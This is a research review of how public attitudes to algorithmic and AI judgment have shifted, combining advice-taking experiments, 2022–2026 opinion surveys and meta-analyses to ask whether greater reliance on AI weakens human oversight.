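# Changing public attitudes to algorithmic judgment and what they mean for human oversight of AI

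## Basic ideas about trusting, using and overseeing algorithms

Psychologists who study how people take advice use "algorithm" to mean any mechanical procedure that turns information into a forecast or recommendation, such as a formula that predicts students' grades, a navigation app or a chatbot. For decades, researchers have reported that people distrust algorithms even where algorithms outperform human judgment. Some people expect this distrust to give way to general acceptance as capable AI assistants spread.

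This report is about whether societies are moving from aversion to appreciation of AI judgment, and whether such a move would weaken oversight, meaning the arrangements by which people watch, check, correct or stop an AI system. The word "trust" makes both questions harder to answer because it covers attitudes and behaviour that need not go together. For example, someone can think AI is bad for society, rate it highly at arithmetic, and copy its answer onto a tax form without checking it.

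### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's when the algorithm's is at least as good. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by about 10% on average, and examines why people still so often choose the human.

Their first experiment asked 361 people to act as business-school admissions officers. Participants used details from real applications, such as test scores and interview quality, to predict how successful each student had been relative to classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same details. The experimenters randomly split participants into four groups. The first watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the true result after each. The second made 15 predictions themselves, with the same feedback.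 The third saw their own predictions and the model's side by side, and the fourth, a control group, skipped this stage. All participants then chose either their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, and earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

Relying on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for relying on their own predictions. But people who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's predictions. People who saw their own, larger errors lost little confidence in themselves. Their average was 2.47, against 2.70 in the control group, and the difference could be due to chance.

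Across the paper's five experiments, 741 people saw both forecasters perform, and 610 of them (83%) saw the model do better. Even these people backed the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one experiment the difference could be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this reaction to driving, where most people shrug off a slow detour they chose themselves but lose confidence in a GPS that sends them on one.

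Part of the problem may be that people expect too much of algorithms at first. In a later experiment on ranking US states by number of airline passengers, participants with no experience of the task expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right.

The effect was also smaller than its reputation suggests. In the same airline experiment, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had seen it perform and make errors.

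### Algorithm appreciation and the weight of advice

Other researchers have nonetheless cited that paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) objected to this reading in *Algorithm appreciation* and reported the opposite pattern, in which people give the same advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. They call this pattern algorithm appreciation.

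To measure it they asked people for an estimate, showed them some advice, and asked again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that a person then covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 130. They moved 30 of the 40 units toward the advice, so the weight they gave it is 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. When the adviser is one randomly chosen person, averaging the two estimates is generally the most accurate policy, which gives a weight of 0.5, but most people move only 30 to 35% of the way.

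In the first experiment, 202 participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, then all read the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the correct weight. Because this figure was an average of 415 earlier guesses, the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm, though a very simple one. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 for the algorithm and 149 for the people. Similar gaps appeared when participants forecast the rank of pop songs and guessed whether two strangers would like each other.

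People can show appreciation in this sense and still give an algorithm's advice too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm had combined the estimates of 314 people, and told others that the advice came from one person drawn from the same 314. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's a weight of 0.24, but the most accurate weights would have been 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person.

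The 2015 paper on aversion and the 2019 paper on appreciation are not evidence of a trend, because the two teams studied people in different situations. The 2015 participants preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw any errors, and the 2019 participants never saw a track record. Logg and colleagues also reran the airline task without showing a track record. In that version, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some of what looks like aversion to machines is therefore attachment to one's own opinion. That attachment may be strongest in experts. In the same set of experiments, 70 US national-security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than lay people's when the advice came from an algorithm.

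### Attitudes, beliefs and reliance

Attitudes are what people say they think or feel about AI. They include general views of AI's effect on society and beliefs about how well it does a particular task. Reliance is whether people accept, adjust or reject a machine's output. General attitudes, task beliefs and reliance can each change without the others changing.

Surveys already suggest that people's general attitudes to AI can differ from their views of how well it does particular tasks and from their use of it. Gallup (2026) reported that Americans' attitudes to AI had cooled after two years of improvement, yet the share who think AI does better than people at helping students with homework rose from 26% to 29%. Homework help was the only task for which that share rose. Pew Research Center (2026) found that majorities think AI is advancing too quickly, while 38% of employed adults said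 they use chatbots at work.

Experiments show that the same person can doubt an algorithm's ability at a task and still rely on it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot, which the instructions introduced only as "an advisor". For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the right answer after each one. These students noticed the errors and rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still adopted its answer on the fifth question.

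That figure should be interpreted cautiously because the students had been unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimated the rate of switching by chance at about 40%. A later experiment by Jones and colleagues ended on a question that participants had answered correctly and with confidence. Participants who had received feedback followed a previously accurate chatbot 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people no longer distinguished between the two. People rarely get such prompt and unambiguous feedback outside the laboratory.

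Stated preferences can also be a poor guide to how people use advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics, but these preferences did not affect how much they changed their views in response to advice. That depended on how far the advice was from their own view and how confident the adviser was. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained that AI invented facts and was weak at mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily, partly because asking a machine was socially easier than asking a human expert.

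Surveys of how much people trust an AI system are a limited guide to how much they rely on it. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in an AI system followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. On that estimate, stated trust accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

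### Which of these matters for oversight

Reliance affects oversight most directly. If a bank employs someone to review an AI system's loan decisions, the bank's protection depends on what the reviewer does when a decision is wrong, and the reviewer's opinion of AI matters only if it affects that response.

The amount of reliance is still the wrong thing to measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes reliance from appropriate reliance, which means accepting a machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If a system makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right, a reviewer who accepts them all catches none of the ten errors. A reviewer who rejects ten at random will, on average, catch one error and throw away nine good recommendations. A perfect reviewer rejects only the ten bad ones. The random reviewer and the perfect one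 have the same rate of overrides (decisions to reject or replace the machine's output), so a count of overrides is a poor measure of whether oversight works.

Deference means accepting an output without forming or using one's own judgment. Frequent acceptance does not prove deference, because someone who carefully checks a very accurate system will also accept nearly everything. Deference and careful checking look different only when the system errs. The danger then is automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

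Beliefs about which tasks a machine does well affect oversight by directing supervisors' attention. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on trust in machines, Lee and See (2004) argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to fully understand. A supervisor who cannot check everything will probably check least where the machine seems most dependable. This is sensible if the machine is dependable there, but if the supervisor overestimates it, errors will go unnoticed.

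General attitudes affect oversight more indirectly, through what voters and customers will accept. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72% of US adults had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Such opinions can lead to human review, but they can't ensure that reviewers do more than approve whatever appears on the screen, even in a country firmly committed to human control.

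### The expected trajectory as a claim that evidence could refute

The expectation, stated precisely enough to test, is that as people gain experience with capable AI assistants, they will feel more positive about AI in general, rate its ability at most tasks more highly, and give its advice more weight relative to equally good advice from humans. The worry about oversight rests on a separate claim that people will then catch fewer of AI's mistakes.

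Public attitudes to algorithmic judgment may well warm, because the systems are improving and people may object less to machine judgment once it is routine. If they do, surveys that repeat the same questions over several years should show the change. Repeats of older experiments should find that the preference for human judgment has shrunk or reversed, for medical and parole decisions as well as for song charts. People should also forgive an algorithm's visible errors more readily than the business-school forecasters did in 2015.

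Evidence that attitudes became more negative as use rose would weaken the idea that people accept algorithms more as they use them more. So would evidence that acceptance grew for some tasks and stalled for others. This second pattern is closer to what Irlenbusch (2026) concludes in *Human Trust in AI* from experiments published since 2020, which is that people rely on algorithms selectively rather than always distrusting or deferring to them.

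Rising use alone is weak evidence that attitudes have changed, since employers can require tools that their staff dislike. Rising reliance is also ambiguous, because people may follow advice more often simply because it has improved. A chatbot of 2026 gives far better advice on most subjects than the statistical models used in early experiments. A fair test has to hold quality constant, as Logg and colleagues did by giving everyone the same numerical advice but labelling its source differently.

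Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes between people who avoid an algorithm because they doubt its ability and those who simply dislike choosing one. Better systems should reduce the doubt but might not change the dislike, in which case some people would still avoid algorithms they admit are more accurate.

Greater reliance on AI does not by itself mean worse checking, so the claim that oversight will weaken needs its own evidence. The best evidence would show whether reviewers catch a smaller share of wrong outputs after they grow used to AI systems than before, when the systems are equally accurate. If people relied on AI more because it had become more accurate, and still caught the same share of its remaining errors, acceptance could grow as forecast without weakening oversight.

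## What opinion surveys show from 2022 to 2026

Several surveys conducted both before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 mostly show attitudes to AI becoming more negative. In most countries with comparable figures, more people use AI than before, but people are more worried about it and less willing to trust it. Their opinion of how well AI does particular tasks has improved slightly, at least in the United States.

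### Attitudes around the world

Since 2022, the polling company Ipsos has asked adults in many countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the results up to 2025. The share who said yes rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has changed little since, at 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, when Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. The rise coincided with the arrival of ChatGPT, but Ipsos has also changed which countries it surveys, which may account for part of the rise.

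The same series that shows rising nervousness also contains the best evidence that attitudes are warming. The share of people who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025, with gains of 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France.

Regional differences are much larger than these changes over time. People in North America and Europe tend to be more nervous and less excited than people in Asia. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited in 2025, and fewer than half of them were nervous. Excitement and nervousness can also rise together. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country, while excitement rose by two.

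Results are gloomier when people have to choose whether their concern or excitement is stronger. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. The median share who were mainly concerned was 34%, against 16% who were mainly excited.

The most useful before-and-after comparison comes from the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, which helped fund it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The share of people willing to trust AI ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria, although online samples in poorer countries tend to overrepresent educated city dwellers.

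The team had already surveyed 17 of these countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. In those countries, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who considered them trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. The share who felt worried rose from 49% to 62%. Over the same two years, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%.

The table shows the change in each country from 2022 to 2024, using the average scores that Gillespie and colleagues published. "Willing to rely" records what people said they would do, so it counts as an attitude here.

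| Country | Willing to rely on AI (1–7) | AI seen as trustworthy (1–7) | Worried about AI (1–5) | Employees using AI at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 3.9 → 3.5 | 4.6 → 4.2 | 2.8 → 3.0 | 36% → 59% |
| Brazil | 5.0 → 4.4 | 5.4 → 5.1 | 2.6 → 3.2 | 77% → 85% |
| Canada | 4.0 → 3.6 | 4.6 → 4.3 | 2.8 → 3.1 | 34% → 58% |
| China | 5.3 → 4.9 | 5.7 → 5.4 | 2.6 → 2.4 | 89% → 93% |
| Estonia | 4.1 → 4.0 | 4.6 → 4.6 | 2.2 → 2.8 | 53% → 69% |
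| Finland | 3.4 → 3.4 | 4.4 → 4.1 | 2.4 → 2.9 | 56% → 57% |
| France | 3.9 → 3.5 | 4.5 → 4.3 | 2.9 → 3.0 | 40% → 57% |
| Germany | 4.2 → 3.6 | 4.6 → 4.3 | 2.8 → 3.2 | 41% → 50% |
| India | 5.4 → 5.2 | 5.8 → 5.6 | 2.6 → 2.8 | 89% → 96% |
| Israel | 4.2 → 4.0 | 4.9 → 4.4 | 2.5 → 3.0 | 51% → 60% |
| Japan | 4.0 → 3.3 | 4.5 → 4.4 | 2.8 → 3.1 | 49% → 51% |
| Netherlands | 4.0 → 3.6 | 4.5 → 4.2 | 2.4 → 3.0 | 31% → 49% |
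| Singapore | 4.4 → 4.3 | 4.9 → 4.8 | 2.6 → 2.9 | 67% → 77% |
| South Africa | 4.7 → 4.6 | 5.3 → 5.1 | 2.6 → 2.9 | 72% → 84% |
| South Korea | 4.1 → 4.1 | 4.7 → 4.6 | 2.8 → 3.0 | 51% → 67% |
| United Kingdom | 4.1 → 3.7 | 4.6 → 4.4 | 2.6 → 2.9 | 37% → 60% |
| United States | 4.2 → 3.9 | 4.7 → 4.4 | 2.6 → 3.0 | 37% → 66% |
| All 17 | 4.3 → 4.0 | 4.8 → 4.6 | 2.6 → 3.0 | 54% → 67% |

The country figures give little support to Gillespie and colleagues' view that people became more cautious because using AI taught them its limitations. In Japan, workplace use hardly grew, yet willingness to rely on AI fell further than anywhere else. In South Korea, workplace use grew by 16 points and willingness to rely on AI did not change, while the share of people excited about AI rose from 57% to 75%. Across all 17 countries, growth in workplace use has practically no correlation with the change in willingness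 to rely on AI, though this is a crude test, partly because use had little room to grow in countries such as India, where 89% of employees already used AI in 2022.

Gillespie and colleagues point out that the 2022 and 2024 samples are independent, so comparing them shows how national averages moved but not whether any individual changed their mind.

The comparison also leaves out generative AI, which produces text and images on request. Each respondent answered questions about one kind of AI, and the team asked about only three kinds in both years: AI in general, AI that informs medical decisions, and AI that informs hiring and promotion. Many of the people whose trust fell were therefore judging a hospital's or an employer's system, while the tools employees used most were chatbots. Some of the gap between use and trust may come from comparing different kinds of AI.

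### American attitudes

Pollsters have tracked attitudes in the United States in more detail. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys of random samples of US adults. In every survey, more people viewed AI negatively than positively.

One of the five, by the Pew Research Center, continues a series that began in 2021. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In November 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. In June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech as an example, but the change in wording is probably too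 small to explain such a large shift.

Americans' attitudes to AI improved and then worsened again. Gallup, working with Bentley University, found that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. In May 2026 it was back up to 39%, while 52% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good and 9% said it does more good.

Young adults' views of AI worsened the most. Gallup found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) likewise found in June that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first time a majority of them had said so. They are now as concerned as people in their 30s and 40s and people aged 65 and over.

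This fits poorly with the idea that people accept AI more as they become familiar with it, because young adults are also among the heaviest users. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 73% of people aged 18 to 29 used AI in their personal lives in November 2025, compared with 50% of those aged 60 and over.

In the population as a whole, AI use is also widespread while expectations are low. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported on a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. About half used chatbots, and 44% used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier. Pew changed the wording of these questions in 2026, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Four in ten expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and far fewer expected a positive one. Fewer people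 (31%) expected a negative effect on their own lives, and about a quarter expected a positive one.

Most surveys from autumn 2026 found little easing of concern about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good, about the same as in March. In an October Ipsos survey that Roser cites, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% said AI was developing too fast.

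One exception was Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), which found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. This could be the start of a recovery, but one month's change in a single poll is weak evidence, and other polls taken around the same time remained clearly negative.

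Worry about AI also differs by party. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. The gap was smaller on Pew's broader question. Roser reports that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI.

### Competence, trust and use

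Americans' beliefs about AI's abilities have changed differently from their general attitudes towards it. In 2023, Bentley University and Gallup found that about two-thirds of Americans thought AI did worse than humans at driving, giving medical advice and recommending whom to hire. By 2026, Gallup found that the share who thought AI did worse had fallen by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of this shift was to the view that AI does these tasks about as well as people, and the share who thought AI did them better barely changed. Opinion on hiring did not change.

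These changes are small given how much AI systems improved over the three years, but they are in the expected direction. The share of people who see AI as harmful was almost the same at the end of the period as at the start.

Americans' trust in AI-generated information has not risen along with their use of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked them how much of the time they could trust such information. In April 2025, 22% said "almost all" or "most" of the time, and in March 2026, 21% did. The share who answered "hardly ever" went from 24% to 27%. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research a topic they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%.

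NORC got a more favourable result in November 2025, when 5% of 1,090 adults said they had a lot of trust in information provided by AI and 45% said they had some. The two surveys may not conflict much, because about half of Quinnipiac's respondents chose "only some of the time", and many of them would probably have told NORC they had "some trust".

It is reasonable to consult an often unreliable source if you check what it tells you, but many people don't check AI output. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), the university's summary of its 47-country survey, reports that 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Stanford HAI reports that 53% of employees in the same survey trusted AI for work. The difference between 66% and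 53% suggests that some people use AI output unchecked even though they don't trust the tool.

The 66% figure is self-reported, and it is the share of employees who admitted to using AI output without checking it, rather than the share of outputs that went unchecked. Even so, general wariness about AI does not seem to be enough to make people check a particular answer.

Frequent users of AI trust it more. In NORC's November survey, 80% of daily users had at least some trust in AI's information, compared with 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it. Daily users were also more likely to think AI would make society better (66%, compared with 19% of people who never used it). NORC concludes that familiarity appears to build confidence.

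A single survey can't establish that using AI makes people trust it, because people who already trust AI are more likely to start using it. The national trends also count against a strong effect. Between Quinnipiac's two surveys, the share of Americans who volunteered that they never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. If using AI reliably made people trust it, average trust should have risen slightly, but it didn't. The newer users may have been more reluctant than the early enthusiasts, or bad news about AI may have offset any confidence they gained.

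### Why attitudes soured as use grew

Convenience explains much of the growth in use. A chatbot directly benefits the person using it, while many of the harms people fear would fall on society. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of US adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought they hurt it. In the 47-country survey, Gillespie and colleagues found that people had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security or effect on society. Someone with those views can reasonably use AI every day and still wish it had not become so widespread.

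Some people also use AI partly because they feel pressure to. Half of the employees in the same survey worried about being left behind if they didn't use it. The growing dislike of AI needs another explanation, since convenience and pressure can only explain why people use it despite disliking it.

Question wording strongly affects how negative the public looks. In the Pew and Gallup surveys that Roser compared, people could choose a middle answer, and only 9% gave a positive one. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and 34% expected more good than harm. Saying that only 9% of Americans see much good in AI would therefore be misleading. "AI" also means different things to different people. When Pew asked what technology first came to mind, about three in ten mentioned chatbots and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction, according to Gottfried and colleagues.

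Quinnipiac has kept the same question in its polls, so wording is unlikely to explain changes in the results. The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who expected more good fell from 38% to 34%, and the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. More of the increase in pessimism may therefore have come from people who were undecided in 2025 than from people who had been optimistic.

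Distrust of the companies that make and use AI fits the timing better. Bentley University and Gallup found in 2023 that 21% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. Gallup reports that this share rose to 31% in 2025, as fewer people saw AI as harmful, and fell to 27% in 2026, as more people did. Among adults under 30, whose views of AI worsened most, the share fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

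Quinnipiac University polls show similar results. The share of respondents who thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% in 2025 to 47% in March 2026. In September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the same poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

Causation could run the other way, since people who become more negative about AI for some other reason may then think less of the companies behind it. But if general attitudes to AI partly reflect what people think of those in charge of it, making AI more accurate won't necessarily improve those attitudes.

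Fear for jobs has grown too. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in less than a year. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* (2026), 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024.

Most workers are less worried about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 30% of employed people were very or somewhat concerned that AI would make their job obsolete, up from 21%.

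Fear of job losses plausibly explains why attitudes to AI worsened in 2026, but it doesn't explain well why they improved earlier. In Gallup's series, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs barely changed while attitudes improved, going from 75% in 2023 to 73% in 2025. It then rose to 79% in 2026, when attitudes worsened.

Worry about work may also help explain why people can come to like AI less even as they rate its abilities more highly. A system that gives financial advice as well as a person does is more useful to customers than one that gives bad advice, but it is also a greater threat to financial advisers. People who worry mainly about work may therefore like AI less when they see evidence that it is competent.

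## What two decades of experiments show

Experiments give more support than surveys do to the idea that people are coming to accept AI judgment. Two large meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, found that people's preference for humans over AI is small on average and has shrunk over time. A third tested for a trend but did not list one among its main findings. Much of this research predates ChatGPT, though, so it is weak evidence about the years in which survey respondents became more negative.

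### How a meta-analysis can detect change

Each experiment compares how people respond to an AI system and to a human doing the same job. Because experiments use different scales, researchers convert each result into an effect size, Cohen's d:

d = (average response to AI − average response to the human) / standard deviation

Suppose people rate their trust in a human financial adviser at 5.1 out of 7 on average and their trust in an AI adviser at 4.8, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. The effect size is −0.3/1.5, or −0.2. A negative effect size means people responded worse to the AI.

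To look for change over time, researchers fit a regression that predicts each effect size from the year of publication:

effect size = a + b × publication year + error

If b is 0.02, the model predicts an effect size 0.2 higher for an experiment published in 2020 than for one published in 2010. Researchers can add other predictors, such as the type of task, to see whether the trend remains after controlling for them.

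This method is practical because no one has to run the same experiment twice. But the experiments of 2010 and 2020 involved different people, tasks and machines, which limits what the method can prove.

### How much the gap has shrunk

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from experiments with 76,142 participants. The average effect was −0.21, a small preference for humans. The effect moved closer to zero in the most recent years, mainly for judgments of competence and performance.

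The table shows the averages by period from *Descriptive Statistics*, the results file that Zehnle and colleagues published with their data.

| Year of publication | Number of effect sizes | All responses | Judgments of competence and performance | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 14 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | 29 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
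| 2015–2019 | 97 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020–2023 | 300 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

People rated AI as more competent in every successive period, and by 2020–2023 they rated its competence about as highly as that of humans. Their feelings and behaviour towards AI remained somewhat negative. This fits Antoniou's distinction between doubting an algorithm's ability and disliking the choice to use one, since the doubt seems to have faded more than the dislike.

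Nearly all of the improvement in the overall average came after 2019. The average was no better in 2015–2019 than before 2010. The early figures are uncertain, because only 43 of the 440 effect sizes come from before 2015.

*Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Valenzuela's university, Esade, reports that resistance has declined "especially since 2022", when ChatGPT appeared. The data can't show much about that period, because the newest studies were published in 2023 and few of the experiments can have used ChatGPT. The improvement in the table therefore mostly came before the souring that surveys recorded after 2022, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Zehnle and colleagues invite other researchers to add new results to their dataset, which could eventually show whether the improvement continued.

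*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) found a similar but slower trend. It combined 287 effect sizes from experiments with 119,358 participants, and the average was −0.150. With a gap of this size, a randomly chosen person's response to an AI would be more favourable than another randomly chosen person's response to a human about 46% of the time.

In their regression, the effect size rose by 0.020 per year (p = 0.027). At that rate, a gap of 0.15 would close in 7.5 years.

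This calculation illustrates how small the gap is, but it would make a poor forecast. The 0.15 is an average over all the studies, old and new, so the 7.5 years don't start from today. The yearly rise is also very uncertain. Its standard error is 0.009, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.002 to 0.038, so closing the gap could take anywhere from about four years to more than sixty. There is also no reason to expect attitudes to change at a steady rate. The jump of 0.30 between the last two periods in Zehnle and colleagues' data would have taken 15 years at Li and colleagues' rate.

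### Advice, action and behaviour

Li and colleagues found that people were much less willing to accept AI that carries out decisions with little or no human intervention than AI that gives non-binding advice. With other features held constant, acceptance was 0.335 lower for AI that carries out decisions, more than twice the average gap between AI and humans.

Zehnle and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared levels of autonomy. The average effect was −0.28 for highly autonomous AI. For AI with limited autonomy it was −0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

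Reluctance to let AI act should lead people to keep a human in charge of the final decision. People resist AI least when it recommends and a person approves, but oversight then depends on that person continuing to think. These experiments measured whether people accepted AI, not how carefully they checked it.

Li and colleagues also found that acceptance was 0.266 lower in experiments that measured behaviour than in those that measured attitudes. If that is right, attitude surveys would overstate how readily people hand decisions to AI.

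This result is less secure than the one about acting and advising. It comes from the regression that holds 21 other features constant. In a simple comparison, the average was −0.174 for behaviour and −0.122 for attitudes, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.738). Li and colleagues also count intentions as behaviour, and 280 of their 287 effect sizes come from hypothetical scenarios. Zehnle and colleagues found slightly less aversion in studies that measured actual behaviour (−0.14, against −0.23 in the others), but that difference could also be due to chance.

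Financial incentives had a clearer effect in Li and colleagues' data, where acceptance was 0.360 higher when participants could earn extra rewards, for example for accuracy. Some of the aversion people express in questionnaires may therefore disappear when a worse forecast would reduce their earnings.

Even if people are more cautious in behaviour than in attitude, that is compatible with the survey finding that many employees use AI output without checking it. The experiments offered a choice between an AI and a human doing the same job, whereas an employee with a chatbot is often choosing between accepting its answer and doing the work alone, which is harder.

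### What a near-zero average can hide

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) analyzed 163 studies to explain why some experiments find aversion to AI and others find appreciation. They argue that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at a task and don't think the task calls for personal treatment.

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. They are reluctant to use it to diagnose skin cancer or recommend films, even where it does as well as people or better, because they want their individual circumstances or tastes taken into account.

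The researchers had raters score each task on both dimensions. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives the average effects when the tasks are split at the median score:

| | Little need for personal treatment | Strong need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

The right-hand column is evidence against the idea that better AI will win general acceptance. For tasks where people want personal treatment, they were about as averse to AI they considered highly capable as to AI they did not. Higher perceived ability went with greater acceptance only for impersonal tasks. The table compares different tasks, so attitudes to any one task might not follow this pattern as AI improved. People might also stop thinking of AI as impersonal once they have used a chatbot that remembers them.

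Qin and colleagues' supplement lists publication year among the influences they tested, but their abstract does not include it among the important ones. Those include whether a study measured attitudes or behaviour, and appreciation was stronger in attitudes, as in Li and colleagues' regression. Appreciation was also stronger in countries with lower unemployment, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), perhaps because people there worry less about being replaced. The studies end in 2022, so this analysis would have missed any change that chatbots caused.

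Averages also differ widely between fields. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of −0.12 in operations and management, −0.40 in social welfare, −0.45 in law and public safety, and −0.80 in transport, although the transport figure comes from only seven effect sizes. They estimate that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie between −1.20 (strong aversion) and 0.78 (strong appreciation). An average can be near zero even if most people refuse an AI judge and prefer an AI accountant.

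Differences can be just as large within one industry. *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that aversion was stronger in luxury settings and weaker or even reversed in standardised hotels and in embarrassing situations, where guests may be glad that no person is there to judge them.

### Whether people changed or the experiments did

Since reactions depend so much on the task, a trend could appear because researchers changed what they studied. If they moved from experiments on parole to experiments on sales forecasts, average acceptance of algorithms would rise even if nobody had changed their mind about either task.

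The choice of human competitor could have the same effect. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.27 when experiments compared AI with a human expert and 0.01 when they compared it with a non-expert. If every early study had used experts and half of the later ones had, the average would have risen from −0.27 to −0.13 with no change in opinion. That rise is about half of the improvement between the last two periods in their data.

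Li and colleagues' estimate is less vulnerable to this problem because their regression controlled for whether tasks involved moral judgment or sensitive personal data, along with several features of the AI. It did not control for whether the human alternative was an expert. It also did not fully account for improvements in AI, because it included only whether participants saw the AI as more capable than humans, which was true of 21 effect sizes. Some of the upward trend may therefore reflect improvements in AI rather than greater public acceptance.

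Researchers' interests may have shifted too. After Logg and colleagues showed in 2019 that algorithm appreciation was possible, other researchers had more reason to look for it and journals had more reason to publish it.

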